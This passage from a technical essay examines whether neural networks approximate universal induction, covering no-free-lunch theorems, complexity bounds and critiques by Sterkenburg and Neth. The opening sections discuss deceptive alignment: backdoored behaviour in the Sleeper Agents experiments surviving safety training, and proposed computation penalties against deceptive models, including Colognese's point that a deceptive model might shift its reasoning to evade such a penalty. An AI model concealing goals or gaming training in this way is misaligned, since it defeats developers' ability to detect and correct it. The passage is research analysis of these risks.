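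Hubinger also cites the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained language models to misbehave under certain conditions and then gave them safety training. The misbehaviour disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones, which is some evidence that ordinary training does not automatically remove extra reasoning. But as another commenter objects, the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the result may not carry over to deception that arises by itself. The experiments also tested safety training rather than a penalty on computation.

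### Adding a charge to training

If ordinary training contains no charge for time, developers would have to add one. Colognese sketches several ways to do so:

- Train a small network, and move to a slightly larger one only if it performs badly. This limits the worst case but requires repeated training.
- Let a network feed its output back in as input, and slowly raise the number of passes until it performs well. Charging for the average number of passes would turn this into an average-case penalty.
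- Attach an output to each layer and reward the network for answering early.

Each method requires someone to choose a penalty large enough to have an effect but small enough that the network can still do the task. Colognese also warns that a model that was already deceptive might hold back a key part of its calculation in the early layers to gain more time.

Choosing the smallest network that fits the data could also harm generalisation. As networks grow, their performance on new data often gets worse until they are just large enough to fit the training data, and then improves again, a pattern called double descent. The smallest network that fits would therefore be at the point where performance is worst. Hubinger suggests penalising depth instead, since networks with very different ratios of depth to width can perform about equally well. *Distillation of "How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?"*,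 which summarises Hubinger's later view, says that deceptive models are probably slower than honest ones, but that a bias towards less computation would make models too uncompetitive for the strategy to be workable.

A direct test would need a task with two known solutions that require different amounts of computation, and a way to tell which one a network had learned. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues nearly meet these requirements, because removing the second attention layer reveals whether a network relies on it. A researcher could penalize use of that layer and measure how much the networks' reliance on it changes. Judging by the earlier results, a penalty that reduced this reliance would probably make networks worse at sorting long lists but better at finding the smallest number in them.

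## Whether universal induction explains why networks generalise

Suppose trained networks behaved roughly like M. This would explain their success on new data only if there were reason to expect M itself to succeed. The no-free-lunch theorems limit what that reason can be, because they rule out any guarantee that covers all possible data.

### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version of the theorem by counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, then k^(n−m) functions agree with m observed values. At any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions return each possible output. In the earlier example with whole numbers from 0 to 18, n and k are both 19 and m is 3, so 19^15 functions return each possible value for the input 0. A learner that considers all functions equally likely therefore has a 1 in 19 chance of predicting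 that value correctly, the same as before it saw any data.

According to classical learning theory, one should choose a small class of functions in advance. Few functions in a small class can fit the training examples by luck, so one that fits them will probably do well on new examples too. In the example, there are 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀ and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and one of them fits the three observed values and returns 9 for the input 0. Size alone gives no reason to prefer the straight lines to this class. The theory therefore gives a reason to avoid large classes, but no way to tell which small class contains a good approximation to the true function.

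Experience with earlier problems does not settle the choice, because the same counting applies to it. Here, each earlier problem counts as a single data point whose value is a whole function. Many assignments of functions to problems fit these data points, and each of the roughly 2 × 10^24 possible functions for the next problem appears in the same number of those assignments.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function, and each day only the creatures that return the day's input survive. Suppose the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population started with all functions in equal numbers, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive a new input on the fourth day. They do better than chance only if the starting population contained disproportionately many suitable functions.

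These results average over every possible function, and most functions look like random noise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that giving all functions equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In their simplest example, someone guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Giving the eight histories equal probability means assuming that each morning's outcome is decided by a fair coin, which nobody can learn to predict.

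Rejecting that assumption leaves open what should replace it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that a learner does well when its bias matches the problems it meets. If it beats another learner on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. This applies even to testing on held-out data, which Solomonoff relied on to judge approximations to M. Averaged over all problems, choosing the method with the most errors on held-out data works as well as choosing the one with the fewest. The second choice is undoubtedly better in practice, but Wolpert notes that nobody has formalised the assumption that makes it better. Wolpert also objects that attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field K and M belong to, assume a particular prior.

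Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw the milder conclusion that many standard methods are justified relative to the user's choice of hypotheses. These methods take a set of hypotheses as input along with the data, and for suitable sets one can prove that such a method does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes explicit that the choice itself has no absolute justification.

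### Evidence that data and networks are both simple

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that no free lunch theorems have little bearing on practice. They argue that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that networks generalise because they are biased towards low complexity.

They use trained networks to show that the data are simple. Anyone who has the inputs and a network can recover the labels from about as many extra bits as the network's total log loss. The size of the compressed network plus these bits is therefore an upper limit on the complexity of the labels. For most of the tables and image collections they tried, the total was well below the number of bits that random labels would need. Random labels allow no such saving. If n labels come at random from C classes, then with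 probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p has an average training loss, in bits, of at least

$$\log_2 C-\frac{K(p)+2\log_2 K(p)+\log_2(1/\delta)+c}{n}$$

where c is a constant. With a million yes-or-no labels, a classifier with a 10,000-bit description can save only about 1% of the bits.

To test whether the networks' preference is general, Goldblum and colleagues gave image-recognition networks tables of data about subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts. Each column of a table became one pixel, so the resulting pictures had no meaningful layout. The networks still predicted well, and a bound that uses their compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy. By this bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

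$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where K(h) is the length of the network's compressed description. For a description of 10,000 bits and a million examples, the test error is at most about 6 percentage points above the training error.

The bound explains why a compressible network that fits its training data also does well on new data. But the same formula holds for any prior chosen in advance, with −log₂ of the network's prior probability in place of K(h). The bound doesn't explain why networks with short descriptions in an ordinary code, rather than some odd one, fit real data so often.

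Goldblum and colleagues also measured the probability that GPT-3 gave to number sequences generated by small formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The average probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, since people probably write simple sequences more often than complicated ones. Untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, also produced simple sequences exponentially more often. However, that experiment measured complexity only by the length of the repeating pattern in a ten-symbol sequence, which leaves out most of the patterns a program can produce.

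The match with K cannot be exact. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer performs a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the evidence, but they ask what the data are simple relative to, and why. If the answer is that this kind of simplicity has worked on past data sets, that is an inference from earlier problems, and the counting argument applies to it too.

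### Short relative to what a learner already has

Their proposal is to drop the absolute measure of simplicity and consider which predictors someone could build. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it using anything the learner already has, such as software, data sets and trained models. Similarly, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, and someone who knows the play needs only its title. A predictor that contains next year's sports results is not accessible, so doing worse than it does not count against a learner.

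In the formal version, the universal machine can read from a store q of existing information. M^q(x) is the chance that a random program with access to q prints an output that begins with x, and the total log loss of this predictor is L_q(x) = −log₂ M^q(x). Now take a rival predictor with code p, and let L_{p,q}(x) be the universal predictor's loss when the store contains p as well as q. The difference

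$$I_q(p:x)=L_q(x)-L_{p,q}(x)$$

is the information that p carries about x beyond what q already provides. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that for every data sequence x,

$$L_q(x)-L_{\text{rival}}(x)\;\le\;I_q(p:x)+c$$

where c depends only on the machine. The proof has three steps:

1. With p in the store, a short program can run the rival. The universal predictor with access to p therefore loses at most a constant number of bits more than the rival does.
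2. Adding q to the store raises the loss by at most another constant, because a program can ignore q.
3. The rival's loss is therefore at least L_{p,q}(x) minus a constant. Subtracting it from L_q(x) leaves at most I_q(p:x) plus a constant.

The usual bound for M grows with the length of the rival's description, even if most of it is unrelated to the data. If a rival's code includes a million random bits unrelated to x, the usual bound allows a regret of a million bits, while I_q(p:x) stays small. If those bits are instead a copy of the data to come, I_q(p:x) is about a million, and M's regret can be that large.

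Clever design cannot reliably produce such a rival. If a program r generates the rival's code using q and random bits, the code carries on average at most about |r| bits of extra information about x. The proof also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k). Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to human engineers too, assuming that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process.

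This answer to the no-free-lunch theorems implies only that no accessible alternative will predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well. It also suggests a way to diagnose errors. If a network recognises water birds by the background, and M^q would do the same with the same information, then correcting the error requires more information rather than a better learning algorithm.

The guarantee covers only log loss. If a predictor has to guess 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of errors, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half right. That sequence is incomputable, so it's unlikely to occur naturally.

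For neural networks, a more serious limit is that the theorem ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between time and data aside. Suppose the store contains the code of a pseudorandom generator, and a rival has the 128-bit seed that produced a million bits of data. By the theorem's measure, the rival has at most about 128 bits of extra information, because M^q can try every seed. A real network cannot, so its regret against this rival would be close to a million bits. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge a similar consequence for the transformer. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have discovered it by search, so the decades of research that led to it may count for almost nothing by the theorem's measure.

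The theorem also bounds the universal predictor's regret against a network. Explaining why networks generalise would require the reverse bound, on the network's regret against the universal predictor. For that, Ebtekar and colleagues have only preliminary evidence, such as Buzaglo's theorem about random networks and Jacot's about circuit size. They say it is not yet known whether networks favour all short programs.

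### Whether the description is empty

Sterkenburg doubts that describing machine learning as approximating universal induction means anything. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its computation so that the predictor is the only program the machine runs within those limits. The predictor then counts as an approximation to the version of M built on that machine. Since this is as true of a network that only memorises, or a rule that always expects the pattern so far to break, as it is of a network that generalises, the description cannot explain why some predictors succeed.

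One reply is to fix the machine before looking at the network. On an ordinary machine with a small instruction set, a trained network with billions of weights is not a short program, so the claim is no longer true by construction. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on a common machine of this kind and put everything else they know into the store q. Anyone making the claim would also have to fix the contents of q beforehand, because if q contains the trained network, M^q predicts almost as well as the network whatever the network does.

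With both fixed, one can ask how many more bits the network loses than M^q on given data. The claim is then definite, but it is hard to confirm because a computer can approximate the loss of M^q only from above. A researcher can show that a network falls short of M^q by finding a program that predicts better, but has no general way to show that the network comes close.

Sterkenburg also asks why anyone should want to approximate M. M is distinctive because it is guaranteed to eventually learn every computable pattern, and no computable approximation has this property. It is also unclear whether the preference for short programs contributes to this guarantee. One can define the same family of universal priors by picking each program's bits with a biased coin instead of a fair one, and a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. The guarantee holds because every computable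 hypothesis has some positive weight. This leaves the practical advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which Sterkenburg considers too weak to be useful.

Some approximations keep part of the guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that gives shorter programs a larger share of its time, much as Levin search does. It competes with every predictor that is both short and fast.

Cowsik and colleagues showed in self-play experiments that the weights also matter a great deal when data are limited. But this supports Sterkenburg as much as the defenders of M, because universality then does not specify most of what determines a network's predictions.

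The experiments on random networks raise a similar problem. Mingard and colleagues found that such networks favour functions with short descriptions under Lempel-Ziv compression, and saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but thinks it identifies one particular bias, and that the next question is which kinds of data this bias suits. Every predictor has a simplicity bias in some code, because one can always give shorter code words to the strings to which it assigns higher probability. A match with one popular compressor is therefore not evidence that the networks approximate M in particular.

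Several complexity measures give similar results, including the formulas that Goldblum and colleagues used with GPT-3. Defenders can cite this agreement, but it adds little evidence because the measures tend to rate the same regular strings as simple. Data that a short program can generate but that the measures rate as complex would be more informative. The output of a pseudorandom generator is an example, and networks fail to predict it, just as Lempel-Ziv compressors fail to shorten it.

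### Convergence and approximation together

Neth finds a conflict between two common defences of universal induction. Defenders answer the objection that M depends on the reference machine by saying that its different versions converge as data accumulate, and the objection that M is incomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that defenders cannot give both answers, because computable approximations may give probability zero to different sequences and then need not converge.

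Neth gives a simple example of two priors that differ in this way. One gives every bit a probability of one half, so it gives an endless run of zeros a probability of zero. The other is certain of that run. After a million zeros, they still give the next zero probabilities of one half and one, and they give the statement "only zeros from now on" probabilities of zero and one. Serious approximations would be less extreme, but no theorem rules out lasting disagreement between them. The disagreement can come from the method of approximation as well as from the machine, so even a convincing argument for one natural machine would not remove it.

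If defenders accepted only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, those approximations would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance. But M was appealing because it rules out no computable sequence.

Another possible defence is that M gives a person's real probabilities and the approximation is only a tool for estimating them. Neth replies that a person or machine can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what adopting M would mean. This reply is especially strong for neural networks, because a network's predictions are the numbers it outputs, and nothing in the network corresponds to a separate, incomputable prior that those numbers estimate.

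### What a time penalty changes

A time-penalised prior makes the claim about networks easier to test. For a fixed machine, S_Fast and S_Kt are computable functions, so a computer could in principle confirm, as well as refute, the claim that a network comes close to one of them. In practice, such a test takes so much computation that it is limited to very short strings.

A time penalty also makes Neth's dilemma less severe. The loss bound for S_Kt covers every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, and this class is the same for all ordinary universal machines. Two versions of S_Kt on different machines therefore both predict such a source well on average, so their predictions also converge on average. This is weaker than the convergence of different versions of M, and for sources outside the class the two versions of S_Kt may give different predictions forever.

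However, the guarantee applies to the prior, and resembling the prior on some data isn't enough to extend it to a network. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict all the sources that the bound covers. A time penalty doesn't explain the networks' failure on pseudorandom data either, because S_Kt gives the output of a fast generator a relatively high probability.

The choice of reference machine remains a problem for S_Kt, and in one respect it is a worse problem than for M. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to M's regret, but the number added to S_Kt's regret can grow with the data, because the penalty for running time can change too. On short sequences, a "gruesome" machine can still make a one more likely than a zero after a run of zeros, since a program that outputs the zeros and then a one can be both short and fast.

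A time penalty is also subject to the no-free-lunch theorems. It is another bias, which helps if the data come from fast processes and can hurt if they don't. Schmidhuber tries to justify this bias by arguing that the universe runs on limited resources, but his argument assumes something about physics that we cannot establish from data without some prior bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest studying accessibility under time limits in future work. If S_Kt replaces M, their regret proof should still work for fast rivals, with an extra term that grows logarithmically with the amount of data. But S_Kt penalises the time needed to run a program, not the time needed to find it, so a rival with the generator's seed built in would still count as having only about 128 bits of extra information.
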